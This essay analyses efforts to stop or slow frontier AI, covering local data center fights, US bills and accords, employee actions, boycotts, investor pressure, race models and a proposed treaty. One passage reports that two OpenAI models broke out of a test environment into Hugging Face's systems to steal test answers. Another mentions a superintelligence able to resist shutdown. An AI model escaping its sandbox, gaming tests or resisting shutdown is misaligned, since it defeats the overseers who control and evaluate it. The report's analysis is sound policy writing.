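Few of the people who oppose data centers are trying to prevent superintelligence. The most common complaints in Data Center Watch's first report were higher electricity bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space. Republican officials also tended to object to tax breaks, and Democrats to the environmental effects. Jamil Davis, who organizes for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time he knocked on a door.

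A rich company can address most local complaints. Microsoft put $31 million into a water recycling system in Quincy, Washington, which it leases to the city for $10 a year. Meta is paying to build and run a power plant for its own data center under a deal with the utility Entergy. Developers can also save water with cooling systems that reuse it, and move noisy equipment away from houses. These measures cost little compared with the chips, so a company in a hurry should be willing to pay for them. New York has already issued guidelines for data centers during its one-year moratorium, and developers may be able to build there under clearer rules when it ends.

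Concessions don't always end opposition. A developer who builds a gas plant to keep a data center from raising its neighbors' bills may face a new campaign about air pollution. Some opponents also want a say in what gets built near them, and money can't replace that. Mahoney traces much of the current movement to black-led groups in Memphis that challenged the pollution from xAI's data center and the lack of public oversight. Those groups have inspired campaigns around the country, but Tennessee still has the world's largest AI data center.

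These problems are common in disputes over AI. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which people made demands of those who build, use or regulate AI systems. Successes were often partial or reversible, and those in charge often responded with strategic concessions and delays. Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after an initial victory, while the other side is supposed to be carrying out its promises.

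Halting a powerful AI project is hard for a coalition whose members want different things. Opponents of frontier AI can gain a lot from joining the data center campaigns, which have the volunteers and election victories that their own movement lacks. But a neighbor who objects to the noise can stop campaigning once the data center is quieter, even though it can still train the same model.

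## Pressure through governments, employees and investors

A national law could forbid AI training, which can continue even after a data center is made quieter. Engineers could also refuse to do the work, and investors could refuse to pay for it. But only a government can order every company in a country to stop at once, so most campaigns for a halt or a moratorium end up asking for a law.

### From opinion to law

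An American law against training more powerful AI would need the support of the House of Representatives, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president. A hostile committee chair can block a bill before the full House or Senate votes on it.

Even wide public support often fails to change US federal policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) compared public opinion with federal policy on 1,779 questions between 1981 and 2002. When about 80 percent of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time. After accounting for the rich and interest groups, Gilens and Page also concluded that ordinary citizens had almost no influence of their own. Other political scientists dispute that conclusion, because rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the questions. The bias toward the status quo is less disputed,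 and it favors AI companies, which can keep training models if Congress does nothing.

Proposals to regulate AI can be weakened before they become law, as happened in California. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to have a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down before they began training it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill after heavy lobbying by technology companies and investors. A year later he signed SB 53, which doesn't limit how powerful a model a company can train, but requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

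Some federal politicians want to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. But that December President Trump signed an executive order to protect AI companies from the cost of complying with varying state laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order among the administration's achievements.

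### Open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. The letter did not produce a pause, though Pi and colleagues credit it with prompting discussion of regulation and safety audits.

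The institute's next major statement, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The proposed ban had no end date, and the statement did not specify who would decide that the conditions had been met. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures.

Company leaders have been willing to sign warnings about AI but not calls for restrictions, according to the explainer *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* The heads of all the major AI companies signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but the statement did not call for limits on development. Musk was the only one of them to sign the pause letter, and by October 2025 none had signed the statement on superintelligence.

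### The White House Accord and the bills

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). On December 3, they agreed on the first deadlines with the administration's AI task force. They are to hire outside auditors by December 31. Control standards and board reviews will follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

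Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. An auditor who discovered a dangerous project could tell the company's board, but the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop the project. The White House has considered making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

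Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much stronger rules that November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length, five generations of models would take 10 to 15 months longer.

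Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Sacks has a point about the audits and assessments, which a small competitor would find harder to afford. But a power to block training would first affect the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic.

Anthropic had been less ambitious in private. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company was circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also have overridden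 some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Developers of the largest models would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, or pay a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill regulates release, so a company could still train a superintelligence and use it internally. The minimum fine is also small for these companies. Over a full year it would come to $365 million, less than 4 percent of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent in 2025. The bill will expire if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

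| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it could do to a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | Produced no pause | Nothing without the developer's consent |
| 2025 statement on superintelligence | Petition | Nothing by itself, though a law on the same terms could ban the run |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with deadlines from December 31 | Nothing; it provides for controls and audits |
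| Amodei's proposals | Essay | Let the government block it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision in October | Little; a court could block a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in 2025 | Nothing; it requires tests before release |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Nothing; it requires safety plans and incident reports |
| EU's AI Act | Law | Make it less profitable by restricting sales in Europe |

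The EU's AI Act has the strongest penalties of any law in the table. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue, The Next Web reported that month. Losing the European market would be expensive, but a company could still train the model in Texas and sell it outside Europe.

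Officials can also act without a new law. In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with American export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials thought it had similar capabilities. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes a government restricting models with few rules and little transparency. These decisions show how quickly a determined government can interrupt an AI company's business. But the officials were reacting to what the models could do, and they restricted access to finished models without ending work on new ones.

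### Money in the 2026 elections

Politicians who propose limits on AI have to consider who might pay to defeat them. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited money on political advertising), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single, light set of national rules for AI. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Neither group was campaigning for a halt.

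The cryptocurrency industry had already shown how such spending can work. In 2024 its super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio. The advertisements hardly mentioned cryptocurrency. Both candidates lost, and in 2025 Congress passed a law the industry wanted. Brown might have lost anyway, since Trump won Ohio by 11 points, but other politicians could conclude that opposing the industry was dangerous.

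The races for Congress in November 2026 are a poor test of which side's spending worked, because a super PAC can improve its record by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway, and few people voted mainly on AI. The votes on local data center measures are clearer evidence of what voters think about data centers, but they don't show whether voters want to ban the training of more powerful models.

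### Why employees have leverage

Engineers can stop working without anyone's vote. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and much of what they know isn't written down, so losing a good team can set a company back by months. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million to leave their employers and join it.

OpenAI's staff showed their collective power in November 2023. When the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back in charge within five days. They used their power to maintain the company's existing direction. Many also hoped to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis had put that deal at risk. Employees who own a lot of stock lose money if the project stops, even if they worry about the project.

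The best-known case of employees ending their company's work on an AI project is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage with AI. After Google's contract became public in March 2018, more than 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, about one in twenty at Google's parent company, and several resigned. That June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

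Employees had less success against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. According to Pi and colleagues, the contract bars the companies from cutting off services because of boycott pressure. Hundreds of workers have protested since 2021, and in 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices. Google could give up Maven easily because it was small and close to expiring, but quitting Nimbus would have meant breaking a large contract that the Israeli government had written with such protests in mind.

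### What AI company employees asked for

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement was published with 1,171 signatories and soon had more than 1,200, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

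The statement contains no request for any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of the signatories, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause" but want the option of one. They also want an outside party to confirm that rivals have slowed down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk going first. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed but added that companies should start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

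Over a thousand people with scarce skills could have threatened to stop work unless their employers agreed to such a plan, but they made a request to the government instead. This made it easy for executives to sign, and their signatures may have made the statement more persuasive to politicians. But a company loses nothing if the government ignores the request.

The threat of a strike may also be weakening as models take over more of the work, although people still decide what to build. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its own software, according to Nolan.

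### Resignations and dismissals

Some employees went further in the autumn and resigned. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", as KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* reported. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

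On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

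The public evidence, as the Associated Press reported it in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), does not show who is right. Companies have legitimate secrets to protect, and researchers can break rules for good reasons. But outsiders depend on employees who talk to them to learn what a company is building, and whatever OpenAI intended, the dismissals could discourage others from doing so. The three researchers said they feared this had already happened.

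### Whether to leave or stay

The day before OpenAI announced the dismissals, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). People who leave withdraw their labor and can speak more freely. A well-known safety team also helps a company recruit idealistic researchers and reassure governments, so the company may lose some credibility when the team leaves.

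The case for staying is that the employees most likely to listen to Bengio are probably the ones a worried public would most want inside the company. If the safety researchers quit and everyone else stays, the company may build the same model with weaker safeguards. Insiders can also test models that no outsider has seen, and may be able to warn of dangers before a release.

Whether an employee does more good by leaving or staying depends partly on the job. An engineer who makes training faster advances the project every day, so leaving slows it at least until the company finds a replacement. A researcher who looks for dangerous behavior might slow a release by staying, if managers act on the findings. A whole team leaving together could delay a model, while a single departure gets only brief news coverage. But an employee who wants to organize such an exit faces the free-rider problem and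 has a financial reason not to try, because they hold many unsold shares in the company.

### Boycotts

Customers have even less to lose by leaving, since they can switch to another chatbot in minutes. QuitGPT, a campaign to cancel ChatGPT, began early in 2026, partly over Brockman's donation to a political group that supports Trump. It grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon just after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

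Uninstalls of the ChatGPT app in the United States rose by 295 percent in a single day, TechCrunch reported, citing the research firm Sensor Tower. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 51 percent the same day. OpenAI soon amended the contract to add limits on domestic surveillance. The boycott was probably one reason, though OpenAI's employees had also criticized the deal.

The effect on OpenAI's revenue was probably small. In early March the organizers claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part. If all of them had canceled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $360 million a year, less than 3 percent of its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so the real loss must have been much smaller.

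Many of those who left went to Claude, so the boycott moved money from one frontier developer to another. Switching can work when customers object to something a rival doesn't do, such as a particular military contract. It is much less useful against frontier AI as a whole, because people would have to give up every company's best models.

### Investors and the Anthropic listing

Geoffrey Miller predicted that moral stigma would lead investors to sell their shares in AI companies. There was little sign of this when Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. That is more than eight times Epoch AI's estimate of what the company spent in 2025.

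More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco that day, and police arrested about four of them, KQED reported. Some wanted AI companies to ban recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and builds its own successor. In New York, police arrested at least four people who tried to block the entrance to the Nasdaq stock exchange's building in Times Square. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the shares rose even though American stock indexes fell to their lowest level in seven months. Investors bought the shares although Anthropic had warned of existential risk in its filing for the sale (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*).

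According to Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*, the New York protesters, unlike most of those in San Francisco, feared that index funds, which buy whatever is in a stock index, would put ordinary people's retirement savings into an AI bubble. They also objected to Anthropic's military work, nine months after people had switched to Claude in protest at OpenAI's military work. An investor who fears a bubble might buy the shares later at a lower price, which would not stop the project.

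Selling shares also puts less pressure on a company than it seems to. When one investor sells, another buys, and the company loses no cash. The sale hurts the company only if it makes raising new money more expensive. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, the economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen show that the size of this effect depends on how much of all investors' money is held by those boycotting, how large a share of the market the targeted companies make up, and how closely their returns follow those of other companies. Using data on existing ethical investment, they found an effect too small to change what companies do.

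AI could be a partial exception, because companies with large AI businesses make up a much bigger part of the stock market than tobacco companies. If many investors refused to own them, the rest would have to hold far more AI shares than they wanted, and would demand a lower price. But a pension fund that avoided such a large part of the market would also take a bigger financial risk with its members' savings.

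Shareholders can vote for a change of policy, but the founders of some AI companies can outvote them. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin do at Google's parent company. Investors have more influence over a company that regularly needs new money, but a company that has just raised $81.3 billion can ignore them for some time.

### How contests over AI end

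In their 2026 study, Pi and colleagues drew 43 cases from an incident database, earlier research and news reports. One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half. They stopped collecting cases when further ones revealed nothing new, so their results show the range of outcomes but can't be used to estimate a success rate.

In 16 of the 43 cases, the organization abandoned a system, a feature or a project. Several of these cases ended within months. In 2020, for example, the British government withdrew an algorithm that had lowered nearly 40 percent of students' exam grades. The harm was obvious, everyone knew who was responsible, and the government could use teachers' assessments instead.

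Six cases ended with a symbolic response or none. Two of these, the 2023 letter and Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic, were the only cases in which people demanded a pause in the development of more powerful AI. Pi and colleagues say the letter failed because the harm still lay in the future and the demand threatened the industry's main business. They suggest that campaigners in such cases first collect evidence and win procedural safeguards. This advice is risky if the point of no return could come before the evidence, though it may be sensible for a welfare algorithm.

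Campaigners did better when they could use an existing law. In 2025, authors who sued Anthropic for training on pirated books won a settlement of at least $1.5 billion, about 15 percent of the company's estimated spending that year. Anthropic also had to destroy its pirated copies. But the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal, and the company went on building more powerful models.

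In the second study, *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) examined why organizations abandon AI systems, including ones the public never hears about. They searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 systems that their owners had abandoned. They also surveyed AI practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects and another five they thought their organizations should have abandoned. A case could have several causes.

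| Factor | 91 public cases | 17 survey cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from the public, users or staff | 45 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Technical problems in development | 23 | 14 |
| Priorities and conflicts within the organization | 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, time, computing power or expertise | 4 | 9 |

Some counts for the public cases differ slightly elsewhere in the study. The columns differ partly because of the method, since a database of controversies will contain many ethical objections. The survey is also very small, but it suggests that organizations often drop AI projects for practical reasons before any outsider can object. One respondent's organization tried to build a language model to compete with the industry, but gave up partly because buying one was easier.

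About 85 percent of the public cases ended only after the system was in use. That would be too late for a superintelligence that could resist being switched off. The practical problems that end most ordinary projects are also rarer at frontier companies, which have plenty of money and expertise. Opponents would have to create such problems themselves, for example by winning expensive lawsuits or persuading key staff to leave.

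Chappidi and Singh also warn that abandoned systems often come back. After Uber stopped testing self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, it continued in Pittsburgh. They excluded many cases from their study because the owner later revived the system or had changed only one feature.

### Whether any frontier project has stopped

No company or government is known to have ended a frontier AI project because of pressure from voters, employees, customers or investors. The closest thing to a halt in 2026 followed an accident. During an internal test that summer, two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the test answers. OpenAI deactivated the more capable model, an unreleased research prototype, and restricted access to it, according to Nolan.

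Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused parts of its work on frontier models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model yet, before the September 9 report.

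Public opposition may have contributed to the pause, since OpenAI knew that politicians and its own staff were watching. But the break-in gave the company its own reasons to stop and check its systems, and it could decide for itself when to resume.

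## What happens when one project stops and its rivals go on

When OpenAI paused part of its frontier work in 2026, nothing required its competitors to do the same. Some people conclude from this kind of rivalry that opposition can change who builds superintelligence, and perhaps when, but not whether it gets built.

### The case that someone will build it

Mustafa Suleyman argues in *The Coming Wave* that for technologies as widely useful as AI, "proliferation is the default". *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes a more general version, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, if funders neglect one route to a capability, researchers reach it later by another, or general progress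 makes the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom notes that the conjecture could be false if some physically possible technology is too difficult ever to develop, or if people never develop it even though other research continues.

The conjecture doesn't explain why a society that has rejected a technology would later adopt it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe suggests that military and economic competition forces it to do so. A society can refuse a machine for moral or religious reasons, but neighbors that adopt it grow richer and stronger, and the society must then copy them or risk decline and conquest. Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that leaders do more to speed up adoption when states compete more intensely.

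Japan fits this account well. In the 1630s its shoguns banned most Europeans and forbade Japanese people to travel abroad. The country still traded with China, Korea and the Dutch, but it had no modern navy when American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded access to its ports. The shogunate fell in 1868. Koyama and colleagues (2018) describe how Japan responded to the growing Western threat by building a stronger state and modernizing, while China did much less.

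The Ottoman Empire's late adoption of printing is a weaker example of a ban than it first appears. Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Germany by the 1450s, but the first Turkish-Muslim press in Istanbul opened only in 1727. Popular accounts blame a ban by earlier sultans. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traces that story to a rumor from early modern Europe and argues that the surviving sources don't support it. Titleman, in *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, lists other explanations for the delay, including opposition from scribes, a lack of buyers and the difficulty of printing Arabic script. Istanbul's Turkish presses produced only 24 titles between 1727 and 1800, which suggests that demand was low. If few people wanted printed books, the delay was slow adoption and tells us little about whether bans fail.

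### Why a long delay may be enough

Japan kept out much of Western technology for more than two hundred years. A much shorter halt could satisfy opponents of AI if researchers used the time to learn how to control a superintelligence. Bostrom's conjecture sets no date, and he allows that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. Even if the conjecture is true, a thirty-year halt could save everyone. Europe's moratorium on GM crops was shorter, lasting about five years, but Sweden has gone without a nuclear bomb for more than half a century.

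AI also has fewer builders than most technologies that spread. Any town with skilled metalworkers could make a printing press, but a frontier AI project needs chips that only a few factories can produce, using lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. According to Barnett, new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. A handful of governments could therefore deny frontier chips to everyone else for years, whereas the shoguns could not stop European shipyards from building ships.

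Those governments also have the most to gain from AI, so the competition Dafoe describes affects them most. Cutting off a rival's chip supply also gives it a reason to build its own chip factories.

### How much time one halt buys

Suppose that one project would reach superintelligence first and its nearest rival would get there *G* months later. If the leader stops, the world gains at most *G* months. It gains less if the halt helps the rival, which may hire the leader's engineers, rent its chips and win its customers. If all this saves the rival *H* months, then

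*time bought = G − H*

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If every developer of closed models stopped and Moonshot carried on, the halt would therefore delay progress by about three months. If extra staff, chips and customers let Moonshot work 20 percent faster, the delay would be about 78 days.

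Stopping a single company would achieve even less. In October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53 on an index of AI capability, while Kimi scored 55 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. If OpenAI alone had stopped that month, three rivals would already have had public models that scored at least as high.

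Scores for public models may understate how far Moonshot is behind the leading companies, which have stronger models that they haven't released. Open-weight models also tend to do better on tests that their developers can see. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put them four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap may also be wider for the most dangerous skills. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

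The formula also assumes that the rival would have made the same progress without the leader. Following is usually easier than leading, since a follower can see which ideas worked and train its models on the leader's output. If the leader stopped, the rival would have to make its own discoveries, so the halt might cause a longer delay than the measured gap.

A halt gains more time if more countries join it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they thought the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

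| Who stops | Who catches up | Approximate time bought |
|---|---|---|
| One of several evenly matched companies | Its competitors | Almost none |
| Every American company | A Chinese company | 3 months on Raschka's figures, 6 months on Scher and colleagues' older estimate |
| Every American and Chinese company | The next closest country | A couple of years |

### Why builders cut corners

The delay helps less if the remaining builders are careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects builders' precautions. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster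 with probability 1 − *s*.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s × e* to the team, so it expects to gain *εse/μ*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε/n*. Teams have no reason to change their safety level once the gain equals the cost, and this happens when

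*s = μ/(en)*

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. So does knowing how capable every team is, because a leader takes more risks when it can see a rival close behind. But Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams makes the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

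In the simplest version, if opponents of AI stopped one of five hostile teams, the chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 75 percent. If they stopped one of two, the remaining team would have nobody to race and could take every precaution. Stopping one team therefore never makes the race more dangerous in this version, though it may help very little.

However, the model leaves out a lot. Its teams choose their safety level once and cannot decide to stop, and no government can make them stop. They differ only in capability, so the model can't show what happens when a careful company drops out and leaves a reckless one in front. Nobody knows the value of *μ* for real AI projects, so the percentages are not forecasts.

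More recent models differ on whether fear of a catastrophe would end the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that players race however large the catastrophe would be. It would hurt them whoever caused it, so it cancels out when they compare moving first with moving second. A 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh gives a more hopeful result, according to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Two firms race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, because once rivals have agreed to slow down, each needs to know that the other is doing so. Ignorance was safer in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the teams had no agreement to keep.

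*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game with human participants, in which falling behind pushed players toward unsafe development. A game among volunteers is very different from decision-making at a company, but the finding suggests that companies trailing their rivals may be more likely to develop AI unsafely.

Supporters of racing often describe the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this description, arguing that people overestimate the benefits of winning, that a racing country increases the danger to itself, and that racing makes its rivals more likely to race. If they are right about the last point, a country that slowed down could also make its rivals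 less eager to race, though it would still have to find out whether they had slowed down.

### Opinion abroad and protest in China

Rival governments may feel less public pressure to stop. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. The two leading countries differed widely in the 2024 edition, in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents and 39 percent of Americans thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese respondents are more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and some may be careful about what they tell a pollster. The question was also about ordinary products, and someone who likes translation apps may still fear superintelligence.

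Chinese opponents of AI can't vote the government out or start an independent national campaign. In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors left a lot of criticism of the government online but removed posts that could lead to collective action. The authorities would probably act against a Chinese version of PauseAI if it announced a march, whatever its views on AI.

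Local protests in China sometimes succeed. In 2007 thousands of people marched in Xiamen against a planned chemical plant, and the authorities moved it to a neighboring city, where it exploded in 2015. Officials in Lianyungang suspended plans for a nuclear reprocessing plant in 2016 after several days of protests. Like opponents of many American data centers, these protesters objected to a site, and the government could find another. A national program to build superintelligence would be much harder for protesters to stop.

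Scientists may have more influence in China than protesters, because some advise the government. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

If China's leaders became convinced of the danger, they could act without waiting for public pressure. In 2021 they banned Bitcoin mining, which, like AI, uses buildings full of specialized chips. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China's share of global mining fell from almost half to about zero within a few months. By autumn it was back to about a fifth, apparently because some miners had hidden their machines. Many others had moved to the United States and Kazakhstan. So even a determined government may have trouble finding all the chips, and a ban in one country can send them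 to another.

### A treaty to stop everyone

Scher, Barnett and colleagues want a global agreement led by the United States and China, each of which could veto decisions. It would aim to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. Their draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform, and compares the computing power of clusters with that of Nvidia's H100 chip.

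| What the treaty covers | Proposed rule | How countries would check |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP; require approval between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve a run in writing |
| Existing chips | Move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site within 120 days | Inspections, and a register that each country updates every 90 days |
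| New chips | Track them from the factory and give 14 days' notice before moving them | Monitoring of the few factories and their suppliers |
| Research | Ban work that advances toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify | Interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies |
| Countries that don't join | Deny them AI chips and the equipment to make them | Export controls, with sanctions and stronger measures if necessary |

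Some existing models were trained with more compute than the limit allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but any further training would be limited to 10²³ FLOP.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own a cluster that had to move. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that speed it would take nearly two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴, so they are willing to leave small clusters unmonitored. They would also restrict research, because better algorithms would let developers build dangerous models with less computation. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, few enough to keep track of.

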